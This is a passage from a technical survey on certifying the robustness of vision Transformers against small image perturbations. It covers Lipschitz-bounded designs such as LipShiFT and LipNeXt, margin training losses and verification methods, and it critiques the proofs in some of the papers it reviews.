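A loose bound is only part of the problem on CIFAR-10. The attack reduced this network's accuracy to 42.7%, so no proof could certify more than that. The same weight-shrinking method certified 69.1% of CIFAR-10 images with one small convolutional network and 57.3% with another, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the Transformer rather than the method.

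The bound itself may also be too small, for two reasons. The main text gives constants for the patch embedding, the attention and the feed-forward layers, but none for layer normalisation, whose gain can reach 1,000. If the converted networks kept their normalisation layers, L is too small and the certificates may be false. Gupta and Verma also compute spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes certificates too large. They recommend Gram iteration, which approaches it from above.

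This danger arises in practice. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues tested the published code for GloRo, a method for convolutional networks. For one model, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for most of the images.

### LipsFormer: a finite bound without certificates

*LipsFormer* (2023) starts from Swin and a related design called CSwin. Besides cosine attention and mean subtraction, it makes two changes that reduce the bound:

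- Spectral initialisation scales each weight matrix so that its spectral norm is 1 at the start of training. Nothing in the initialisation stops the norm from growing later.
- A weighted skip connection returns x + αφ(x) instead of x + φ(x). If the branch φ has constant K, the bound for the sum falls from 1 + K to 1 + αK.

The weighting helps little if K is large. With the cosine-attention bound of 39 million from the previous section, α = 0.1 still gives a bound of 3.9 million for a single layer.

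The paper derives a formula for the whole network's bound and reports high clean accuracy on ImageNet, but its purpose is to stabilize training. According to Luo and colleagues, it argues that Lipschitz continuity matters more for stability than common tricks such as slowly raising the learning rate at the start. Menon and colleagues note that it doesn't report a numerical value of L for a trained network or a robust accuracy, so there is no certified result to compare.

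### Training for a large margin

A known Lipschitz constant L makes certificates valid, but the certified radius can still be small. A 1-Lipschitz network that classifies an image correctly with a margin of 0.01, for example, has a certified radius of only 0.007 on that image. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of images on which the correct class leads by at least √2·L·ε, and margin losses train the network to achieve this lead.

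The simplest training loss is the hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − margin), which is zero for any image that already has a certificate at radius ε. A smoother version subtracts an offset, typically √2·L·ε, from the correct class's score before computing the usual cross-entropy, so the network must raise that score further to achieve the same loss. It also divides the scores by a temperature. Higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

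GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. If the extra class has the highest score, the prediction is not certified at ε. For example, suppose L = 1 and the scores are 4.1 for "dog", 2.7 for "wolf" and 0.3 for "teapot". At ε = 0.5, the extra class scores 2.7 + 0.71 = 3.41, which is below the score for "dog", so the prediction is certified. At ε = 1, the extra class scores 4.11, so the prediction is not certified.

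One weakness of this approach is that the runner-up can change between epochs, so training keeps pushing against a different class. EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), a loss published in 2023 with the convolutional network LiResNet, gives each rival class its own offset. Menon and colleagues describe EMMA as enlarging the margin against all classes, which keeps training steady when the runner-up changes. Brau and colleagues describe the offsets as depending on the runner-up, so that training enforces the full radius only against the class that is close. A later loss, used in the convolutional network BRONet, gives less weight to images whose margin already exceeds the target.

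Because these losses contain L, training has to increase the margin relative to L. The training radius is a separate choice. Menon and colleagues increase it gradually from 0 to 36/255 so that the network first learns to classify.

### LipShiFT: channel shifts instead of attention

LipShiFT, the network of Menon and colleagues, modifies ShiftViT, a 2022 design that replaces attention with a fixed operation. At every position, it takes part of the feature vector from neighbouring positions and keeps the rest. This shift has no weights and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Menon and colleagues then change the other parts:

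- Mean subtraction replaces group normalisation, which has the same problem as layer normalisation.
- MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values, replaces the activation GELU. GELU has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.12, while sorting has a constant of 1.
- A linear residual convolution replaces the feed-forward layer. Its branch contains no activation, so the sum x + Wx is a single linear map whose norm one can compute directly.

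The last change can tighten the bound considerably. For example, if W multiplies every value by −0.5, adding the branch to the skip connection halves the input, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.5. Bounding the skip connection and branch separately gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Menon and colleagues start with orthogonal weight matrices and train with EMMA, but they do not fix L at 1. The reported Lipschitz constants of the trained networks in their main results range from 26.7 to 427. Without the margins, these constants are of little use for judging robustness. The table gives the paper's reported accuracies at 36/255. CHORD LiResNet is a later version of LiResNet trained partly on generated images.

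| Dataset | CertViT | LipShiFT | LipShiFT with generated images | CHORD LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1% | 34.1% | 35.8% | 50.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.3% | 28.1% | – | 37.0% |

LipShiFT and the convolutional CHORD LiResNet both have 49 million parameters, so size does not explain CHORD LiResNet's 13-point lead on CIFAR-10. Size may explain some of LipShiFT's advantage over CertViT, however. Menon and colleagues list CertViT's networks as having 41 to 91 million parameters, but Gupta and Verma's own counts are 4.1 to 9.1 million, which makes LipShiFT between 5 and 12 times larger.

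### Does dropout lower the Lipschitz constant?

Before computing LipShiFT's certified figures, Menon and colleagues take the unusual step of multiplying the network's Lipschitz bound by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate. They say this compensates for the regularisation applied during training but give no proof.

Dropout sets each value in a layer to zero with probability p during training. In PyTorch, the software they used, the standard version also divides the surviving values by 1 − p during training and does nothing at test time, so the tested network's Lipschitz constant contains no factor of 1 − p. An older version of dropout multiplies the values by 1 − p at test time, which can justify reducing the bound. Without that multiplication, a bound scaled by 1 − p is not proven.

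Suppose a network has a true Lipschitz constant of 1 and an image has a margin of 1.4. The correct certified radius is 0.99. With p = 0.5, the scaled bound is 0.5 and the claimed radius doubles to 1.98, even though a perturbation just above 0.99 may change the label.

At dropout rate p, the proven radius is only (1 − p) times the claimed one, so a claimed radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141 falls to 0.127 for p = 0.1 and 0.056 for p = 0.6. When Menon and colleagues varied the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.6, the highest rate gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest verified accuracy. They attribute this to the scaling. A network can thus appear more robust only because its Lipschitz bound was multiplied by a smaller number.

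The claimed certificates may still be true for many images, because a product of layer constants usually overestimates L. AutoAttack did not contradict the claimed totals. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with generated images kept 66.5% accuracy under attack, just above the claimed 65.2%. But this gap is only 1.3 points, compared with 4 to 7 points for three other networks in the paper's comparison. Either a very tight bound or inflated certificates could explain the smaller gap. Until someone recomputes the figures with the unscaled bound, neither the 65.2% nor the 28.1% on Tiny ImageNet is an established certified robust accuracy, so neither can serve as a lower bound on robust accuracy.

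*LipsFormer* also includes DropPath, which randomly skips whole branches during training, in its Lipschitz bound. Every branch runs at test time, so a certificate for the deployed network would have to include all of them.

### LipNeXt: a block that preserves distances

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a network whose constant is 1 by design. It processes a grid of feature vectors, much as a ViT processes tokens. For a grid X, one block computes

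Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

1. The block adds a learned position value p to all channels at each position.
2. It multiplies every feature vector by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.
3. The shift S moves one sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and the same share to the right, up and down. Values that leave one edge of the grid re-enter at the opposite edge. Three quarters of the channels stay where they are.
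4. The block multiplies by Rᵀ, which undoes the first rotation, then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and adds a bias b.
5. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

Each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 because none of its operations can increase the distance between two inputs. The position values and biases are the same for both inputs, so they cancel in the difference. The orthogonal matrices preserve the distance, and so does the shift, because it only rearranges numbers. The absolute value never moves two numbers further apart, though it can bring them closer. A stack of any number of blocks therefore also has a constant of at most 1. The blocks have no skip connections, which would double the bound.

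Finally, the network reduces each channel to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. This step also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, since the lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between the vectors.

The learned matrix R determines which combinations of channels the shift moves. Without the shift, Rᵀ would cancel R and no information would pass between positions. On CIFAR-10, removing the shift lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all channels instead of a quarter gave 67.4%, perhaps because this discarded information about the features' original positions.

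### Why the mixing step is a shift

A certificate is valid as long as no layer increases distances, but layers that shrink distances make the certified radius smaller than it needs to be. If each of 32 layers keeps 90% of the difference between two images, only 3.4% of it reaches the scores, while the proven Lipschitz constant is still 1.

A depthwise convolution, the usual way to mix positions with little compute, replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours in the same channel. Most choices of weights lose information. For example, averaging two neighbours turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. Hu and colleagues state that with wrap-around edges, a depthwise convolution preserves all distances if and only if exactly one weight is nonzero and equals 1 or −1, which means it only shifts the values and possibly flips their sign.

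The theorem is false as stated. The proof shows that the squared weights sum to 1 and that the weights sum to 1 or −1, then assumes without justification that all nonzero weights are equal. The weights ½, ½, ½, −½ on a circle of four positions satisfy both conditions and preserve every distance.

The statement does hold when the kernel is small compared with the grid, as it is in practice. To preserve distances, a convolution's weights must have an inner product of zero with every shifted copy of themselves. If a one-dimensional kernel has at least two nonzero weights, we can shift a copy until its first nonzero weight lies on the original's last one. On a large enough grid, no other nonzero weights overlap, so the inner product is the product of two nonzero numbers and cannot be zero. The kernel can therefore have only one nonzero weight. The argument extends to two dimensions, where a 5×5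 grid is large enough for a 3×3 kernel.

The error does not affect LipNeXt's certificates, which depend only on the obvious fact that a shift preserves distances. The theorem explains why no ordinary depthwise convolution with a small kernel could preserve distances and be more flexible than a shift.

### Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training

An ordinary gradient step would make R and M slightly non-orthogonal. Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks usually avoid this by computing each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, which adds computation to every training pass. Hu and colleagues avoid it by changing the optimiser.

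1. They remove the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality and obtain an update matrix Δ with Δᵀ = −Δ.
2. They replace the current matrix X with X·exp(Δ). The exponential of such a Δ is always a rotation, so the result stays orthogonal.
3. The exact exponential is expensive, but training steps for large networks are small. If the norm of Δ is below 0.05, they use I + Δ + Δ²/2, with more terms for larger steps.
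4. Once per epoch, they compute the singular values of every matrix and reset them all to 1, which removes the accumulated error.

The short formula in the third step stretches a vector by at most about two parts in ten million when the norm of Δ is below 0.05. The reset is there because small errors could still build up over thousands of steps. Leaving it out lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

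Low-precision arithmetic also introduces rounding errors. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, which has two to three significant decimal digits. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. A fully rigorous certificate would need an upper bound on these rounding errors.

### Results up to two billion parameters

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for radii of 36/255 and 1. The table lists each model's clean accuracy before its certified accuracy. LiResNet and BRONet are convolutional networks.

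| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Clean | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt improves on LiResNet by eight points. At 36/255, the paper reports a 3% lead over earlier work, but the comparison covers only networks trained without generated images. BRONet trained with generated images is only half a point behind LipNeXt and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt might also improve with generated images, but Hu and colleagues did not test this on ImageNet.

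Larger models improve certified accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, widening a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding blocks helped less, and going from 64 to 128 brought no improvement. On the full dataset, increasing the parameters from one to two billion raised certified accuracy by about one percentage point at each radius.

The one-billion-parameter model is impressively efficient for its size. A training epoch took 8.9 minutes on eight graphics cards, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet on the same hardware. Certifying a prediction takes a single run of the network and involves no sampling error. But the model's certified accuracy at radius 1 is 22.4%, far below the 64.6% that a smoothed ViT-L reached.

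The training radius has a large effect. The two-billion-parameter model trained for radius 1 has 16 points less clean accuracy than the one trained for 36/255. A user who wants certificates at both radii must choose between the two models, much as a user of smoothing must choose σ. Hu and colleagues train with radii up to 1.5 times the test radius.

### The effect of generated training images

Many certified networks train on additional images from a diffusion model. The images are only for training. The test images are real, and the certificates are as valid as before. Menon and colleagues used three generated images for every real one and gained about two points on CIFAR-10. Larger gains are possible, as the certified accuracies of two other networks on CIFAR-10 show:

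| Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet, 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256M | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

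When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, enlarging it from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network's large margins on its training images do not carry over to new ones. Training on more images reduces this overfitting.

Training on generated images raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by about 12 points for both BRONet and the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. With those images, the two networks differed by only 0.4 points, so the training data mattered far more than the architecture. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues, who cite this result, doubt that such gains can continue indefinitely, because each one requires twice as many images.

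### Are attention-free networks Transformers?

LipShiFT's title describes it as a vision Transformer, while Hu and colleagues call LipNeXt a convolution-free architecture. One can argue that a Transformer is any stack of blocks that alternate between mixing information across positions and processing each position separately, and both networks fit that definition. Hu and colleagues draw on MetaFormer, a 2022 study in which models still performed well when parameter-free operations replaced learned mixing.

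A shift moves the same channels by the same distance for every image, unlike attention, whose weights depend on the image. It also moves information only one position per block.

LipNeXt is closer to a convolutional network than the label "convolution-free" suggests. At each position, the combined operation M Rᵀ S R produces a sum of five learned matrices applied to the vectors at that position and its four neighbours. This is a convolution with a cross-shaped kernel, constrained to preserve distances. The label describes how the software computes the operation, not which functions the network can represent. LipNeXt's results show that a 1-Lipschitz network can grow to two billion parameters, but they provide little evidence about certifying self-attention, since the network contains none.

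### Newer designs that keep attention

CertViT reports certificates at 36/255, the standard radius for convolutional networks, so the October 2026 statement by Brau and colleagues that no Transformer has certificates at comparable radii is too strong if taken literally. CertViT does certify fewer CIFAR-10 images, 33.1% if its bound is sound, compared with 78.1% for CHORD LiResNet. The statement also has to exclude smoothed ViTs, whose certificates come from noise.

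Several newer papers combine attention with Lipschitz bounds or certificates, but none overturns the statement for image classification.

*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes all linear operations inside attention orthogonal and bounds the effect of the softmax. The resulting Transformer has deterministic certificates, and the paper reports better results than earlier certified Transformers. Its experiments are on language tasks, so it provides no certified accuracy for images.

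Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, train Transformers with a penalty on the sensitivity of attention. They test their image models only with attacks, one single-step and one two-step. For text, they report 99.4% certified accuracy on film reviews at a radius of 0.1 in word-embedding space. This exceeds the model's clean accuracy of 91.9%, because they count every stable prediction, including wrong ones.

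Their proof also has gaps. It bounds how far the winning class's score can fall but not how far a rival's score can rise. It also requires the gradient at an unknown point between the original and perturbed inputs, while the stated radius uses the gradient at the original input.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar et al., 2026) reports l2 certificates on CIFAR and ImageNet for HyCAS, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. HyCAS combines Lipschitz-limited convolutions with random noise, some of it in an attention module. Its largest gain in certified robustness over earlier defences was about 7.3%, on chest X-rays. Because HyCAS relies on both convolutions and noise, its results do not show that a standard ViT can have a small Lipschitz constant.

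Work on language models suggests how much accuracy a network may lose when its Lipschitz constant is kept small. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) limits the weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 predicted 21% of the tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. A constrained model that matched the ordinary one had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Its true constant may be far smaller, but a certificate can use only a proven bound.

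*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) treats an attention layer as a small step of gradient descent and shows that the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if the inputs are bounded and the step is small enough. However, this constant only covers changes to one token while the set of tokens it attends to stays fixed. The constant for changes to that set is finite but can be larger than 1. An attacker who alters an image can change both the token and the set at once, so a certificate for pixel changes would have to include both constants.

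## Verifying a trained vision Transformer one image at a time

A global Lipschitz bound has to hold for every image. Verification needs a bound only for images within ε of one given image, so it can work on a trained network without changing its weights. For each layer, a verifier computes a set, called an enclosure, that contains every output the layer can produce from the previous enclosure. The procedure in the section on self-attention does this with balls, but enclosures can have other shapes. The proof succeeds if the correct class scores higher than every other class at every point in the last enclosure.

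The certificate is the largest ε at which the proof succeeds. A failed proof does not settle whether the model is robust at that ε, because enclosures usually contain outputs that no perturbation produces.

Unlike smoothing, verification gives a deterministic answer about the network itself. It also does not require the special layers of a Lipschitz design. However, it cannot make a fragile network robust. An ordinary ViT loses nearly all its accuracy under attack at an l2 radius of 0.5, so verification could certify almost no images at that radius. The ViTs in the experiments below are small, and most had adversarial training before verification.

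### From a ball of pixels to an ellipsoid of tokens

The patch embedding E is linear, so it maps an l2 ball of pixels with radius ε to an ellipsoid of token sequences around the original sequence. The ellipsoid's half-axes are ε times the singular values of E, each repeated once per patch. The longest is ‖E‖₂ε, the bound on token movement from the section on patch tokens. An attacker can reach every sequence in the ellipsoid, so the verifier's set of possible sequences is still exact at this stage.

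Bounding each token entry with a separate interval would be much looser than using the ellipsoid. If E is orthogonal, the ellipsoid for ViT-B/16 is a ball of radius ε, and the smallest box around it has corners √150,528 · ε ≈ 388ε from the center.

Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the normalised tokens, so computing them adds no error. The errors come from layer normalisation, which divides by an uncertain number, and from attention, which multiplies uncertain queries by uncertain keys, applies softmax, and multiplies the result by uncertain values.

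### How one product widens the enclosure

Suppose a query entry q lies between 1 and 3 and a key entry k lies between 2 and 4, so both intervals have width 2. The product qk lies between 2 and 12, an interval of width 10, because each factor's uncertainty is multiplied by the size of the other.

An attention score in ViT-B/16 is the sum of 64 products of query and key entries, divided by 8. If every entry lies between 0.9 and 1.1, each product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, so the score lies between 6.48 and 9.68. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a difference of 3.2 becomes a factor of e^3.2 ≈ 24.5. If the scores for all 197 tokens have this range, an attention weight could be anywhere from 0.02% to 11.1%.

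Much of this range is impossible because all 197 scores use the same query and so partly rise and fall together. Accounting for the shared query narrows the range to between 0.09% and 2.9%. Intervals discard such dependencies, which better enclosures are designed to keep.

### Linear bounds for Transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first verification method for Transformers. They bound every value in the network from below and above by linear functions of earlier values. For a product of q in [l_q, u_q] and k in [l_k, u_k], they use two planes:

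l_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·l_k ≤ qk ≤ u_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·u_k.

Expanding (q − l_q)(k − l_k) ≥ 0 gives the lower plane, and expanding (q − l_q)(u_k − k) ≥ 0 gives the upper plane. A second pair of planes, which touches the other corners, is equally tight on average.

To see the benefit, let q = 2 + t and k = 3 − t, where t depends on the pixels and lies between −1 and 1. The intervals for q and k are the same as before, but now q is large only when k is small.

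| Enclosure of qk | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 4 | 6.25 |
| Intervals | 2 | 12 |
| Planes used by Shi and colleagues | 4 | 10 |
| Second pair of planes | 4 | 8 |
| Upper planes blended, one quarter to three quarters | 4 | 7 |

The blend works because the upper planes become 7 + 3t and 7 − t, and t cancels in the right mixture. The best mixture depends on the rest of the network, so *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it to the property being proved. The paper reports verifying 85% of the cases that existing methods could not. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the same planes in a different way and improves precision on most of its tasks, which all concern text.

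Softmax needs no new idea. The verifier bounds each exponential by two lines, adds them up, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and treats the division as another product. It then substitutes the linear bounds into one another until the lead over a rival has a lower bound of the form a·x + c in the pixels x. Over an l2 ball around x₀, the minimum of this expression is exactly

a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₂.

For an l-infinity attacker, the l1 norm of a replaces the l2 norm. Linear bounds therefore handle either threat model with the same machinery.

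Shi and colleagues tested l2 perturbations on text, not images. Their models classify the sentiment of reviews, have one to three layers, and represent each token as a vector of length 256, called an embedding. The attacker may change the embedding of one word. For each of two datasets, Yelp and SST, the table gives certified radii averaged over ten correctly classified sentences. The upper limit is the distance to the nearest real word that changes the label.

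| Layers | Yelp, certified | Yelp, upper limit | SST, certified | SST, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

On Yelp, adding two layers reduced the certified radius by 85% while the upper limit hardly changed, so the drop comes mostly from looseness in the proof. Plain interval bounds did far worse, certifying a radius of less than a billionth at three layers. Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation to get tighter bounds, so these were not standard Transformers.

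Substituting bounds all the way back through attention took 140 to 181 seconds in a test on smaller models. Shi and colleagues reduced this to about 25 seconds, with almost the same radii, by computing the attention bounds forwards from the perturbed words. The saving depends on only a few words changing. An l2 perturbation can change every patch of an image, so a ViT would benefit less.

### Zonotopes that contain an l2 ball

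A zonotope represents each value in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each between −1 and 1. Values that contain the same symbol vary together, which preserves some of the dependencies that intervals lose. But the symbols vary independently of each other and so range over a box, which means an ordinary zonotope can only enclose an l2 ball in a much larger region.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, solve this with the multi-norm zonotope, the basis of their verifier DeepT. It adds a vector v of symbols whose joint l2 norm is at most 1:

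z = c + a·v + b·u, with ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1 and every entry of u between −1 and 1.

The value z then lies within ‖a‖₂ + ‖b‖₁ of c. Setting an image's perturbation to εv reproduces the ellipsoid of tokens exactly. Linear layers only change the coefficients, while nonlinear operations add new entries to u to cover their error. In the example above, the product is 6 + t − t². The 6 + t stays unchanged, and −t², which lies between −1 and 0, becomes −0.5 + 0.5u. The enclosure runs from 4 to 7, the same as with the best blend of planes.

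Each layer adds new symbols, which have to be merged to save memory. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) notes that DeepT also uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1. That paper instead searches for the exact smallest perturbation that changes a Transformer's answer.

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT achieves average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous best. Huang and colleagues write that DeepT is more efficient than the backward method of Shi and colleagues but does not verify more. Both statements could be true if the factor of 28 refers to the faster method that computes attention bounds forwards. The accompanying code repository, *DeepT*, has threat models for synonym replacement and l_p balls around word embeddings. The repository includes an l2 example with a six-layer text model, and reproducing all the experiments requires a graphics card with 24 GB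 of memory.

### Splitting the problem into cases

If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split an interval in two and verify each half separately. Splitting q at 2 in the example lowers the upper bound on the product from 7 to 6.67, even if the verifier doesn't update the interval for k. This method, branch and bound, is standard for ReLU networks, where a split at zero makes the ReLU linear on both sides.

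Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended it to products, divisions, exponentials and other functions. Their method, GenBaB, works as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds for the whole problem and stop if they suffice.
2. Estimate how much splitting each neuron would improve the final bound, using linear bounds saved from the first step.
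3. Split the most promising neuron at a point taken from a table, which takes about 12 minutes to compute once per ViT.
4. Compute new bounds for both halves, discard any half that is now proved, and continue with the rest until none remain or time runs out.

They tested ViTs with one or two layers on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity perturbations of 1/255, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. They had trained the networks adversarially with perturbations of the same size, because they consider it impossible to verify ordinary networks unless the perturbations are much smaller. The table shows the number of images verified.

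| Layers and heads | Images tested | Linear bounds with optimised slopes | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

These counts are not certified accuracies, because Shi and colleagues first removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that basic linear bounds could already verify. This selection also makes DeepT, which verified at most one image per network, look worse.

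Splitting made a large difference, but almost all of the gain came from splitting the ReLUs in the feed-forward layers. Splitting the other operations, including those inside attention, added only one or two images per network. Standard ViTs use GELU instead of ReLU, but GenBaB can split GELU too. On a small fully connected GELU network, this raised the count from 44 to 82 out of 100.

Larger attention layers remain difficult to verify. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) provides three adversarially trained MNIST networks with self-attention. GenBaB verified 450, 455 and 232 of 500 images on the small, medium and large networks, respectively, against l-infinity perturbations of 0.02. Attacks on the large network failed for 482 images, so 250 of those remained undecided.

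### Exact softmax bounds and the 2026 competition

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the exact minimum of a weighted sum of attention weights when each token's score has its own interval. At the minimum, every score is at one end of its interval. The tokens with the smallest coefficients take their highest scores and the others take their lowest, so the only unknown is how many tokens take their highest. For 197 tokens, this leaves 198 candidates instead of 2¹⁹⁷.

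The tests used small patch-attention models on MNIST with l-infinity perturbations of 0.03. For telling 0 from 1 with 16 patches, the method raised the verified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In selected tests, computing a bound took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds, compared with 268 to 395 seconds for branch and bound.

They also prove that no method can do better using only the score intervals. Improving on this result requires using connections between scores, such as the shared query that reduced the largest attention weight from 11.1% to 2.9% in the earlier example.

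Depth also makes verification harder. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns proofs about a network's internal behaviour rather than its labels, but it propagates enclosures through a four-layer toy Transformer in the same way. At a perturbation size of 0.005, the share of successful proofs fell to 12.5% at layer 2 and to zero at layer 3. Linearising the earlier layers in one step recovered the lost certificates, but this method estimates the linearisation error from 30 sampled points, which cannot rule out a larger error elsewhere.

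Verification tools compete in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools for the next edition. α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, came first. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for an undecided case, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The benchmarks include a ViT set called vit_2023, whose name suggests it is three years old.

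The 2026 rules also tightened the checks on counterexamples, because rounding can make a proof and a counterexample appear to contradict each other. Rounding also means that a "deterministic" guarantee may not strictly hold for the computed result. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, for instance, prove their bounds for exact arithmetic but compute their main results in ordinary floating point.

### How far verification reaches under l2

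The image results above are all for l-infinity, but they imply small l2 certificates. A perturbation with l2 norm at most a changes no single value by more than a, so an l-infinity certificate of radius a is also an l2 certificate of radius a. The two-layer CIFAR-10 ViTs therefore have l2 certificates of 1/255 ≈ 0.004 on the verified images, a thirty-sixth of the usual smallest radius, 36/255. On the two-digit MNIST task, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi verified 26% of correctly classified images at a radius of 0.05, about a third of 36/255.

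Running the verifiers directly on l2 balls would probably give larger radii, because the final step would subtract ε‖a‖₂ instead of ε‖a‖₁, and for a CIFAR-10 image ‖a‖₁ can be up to 55 times ‖a‖₂. Shi and colleagues verified three-layer models directly in l2 and got an average radius of 0.173, but they perturbed one word of a text, and the radius is in embedding units that do not convert to pixels. The verified image models have one or two layers, compared with twelve in ViT-B/16.

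## When two reported figures can be compared

Papers usually report certified robust accuracy as a percentage at each of a few radii. These percentages depend on the test images, the training data and the details of the proof, as well as on the network. Two figures can therefore differ by ten points for reasons unrelated to how robust the networks are.

### Choices that change the percentage

Some papers report certified robust accuracy, which counts only correct predictions that have a certificate, while others report the share of all predictions that have a certificate, including wrong ones. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) gives both figures for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.141, 46.1% of the network's predictions were certified, and 36.0% were both certified and correct.

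The table lists this and other cases in which one choice changed and the rest of the setup stayed the same or nearly the same. The parameter β comes from the privacy inequality for noise added after the patch embedding.

| Change | Network and test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count wrong predictions too | Fully connected, CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 46.1% | Tobler and colleagues |
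| Radius 108/255 instead of 36/255 | LipNeXt 256M, CIFAR-100 | 44.1% | 22.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| Add generated training images | LipNeXt 256M, CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 44.1% | 51.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| 512M parameters instead of 256M | LipNeXt with generated images, CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 51.2% | 55.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| 400 classes instead of 1,000 | LipNeXt 1B, ImageNet, radius 1 | 21.1% | 30.0% | Hu and colleagues |
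| 1,000 noisy runs instead of 300 | ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 51.7% | 56.3% | Yan and colleagues |
| β = 0.01 instead of 0.05 | ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 51.7% | 47.8% | Yan and colleagues |

The last two rows concern a single trained network. Only the amount of sampling or a setting of the proof changed, not the network's robustness.

The pixel space in which a radius is measured can affect its value more than anything in the table. Enlarging and normalising CIFAR-10 images can change a radius by a factor of 31.

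Sampling error depends on the number of test images. For n images and a certified accuracy p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50%, this is 4.4 percentage points for 500 images, 3.1 for 1,000, 1.0 for 10,000 and 0.4 for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. If two papers use the same subset, the comparison is more precise than these margins imply, because both networks are tested on the same easy and difficult images.

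### One noise level or the best at each radius

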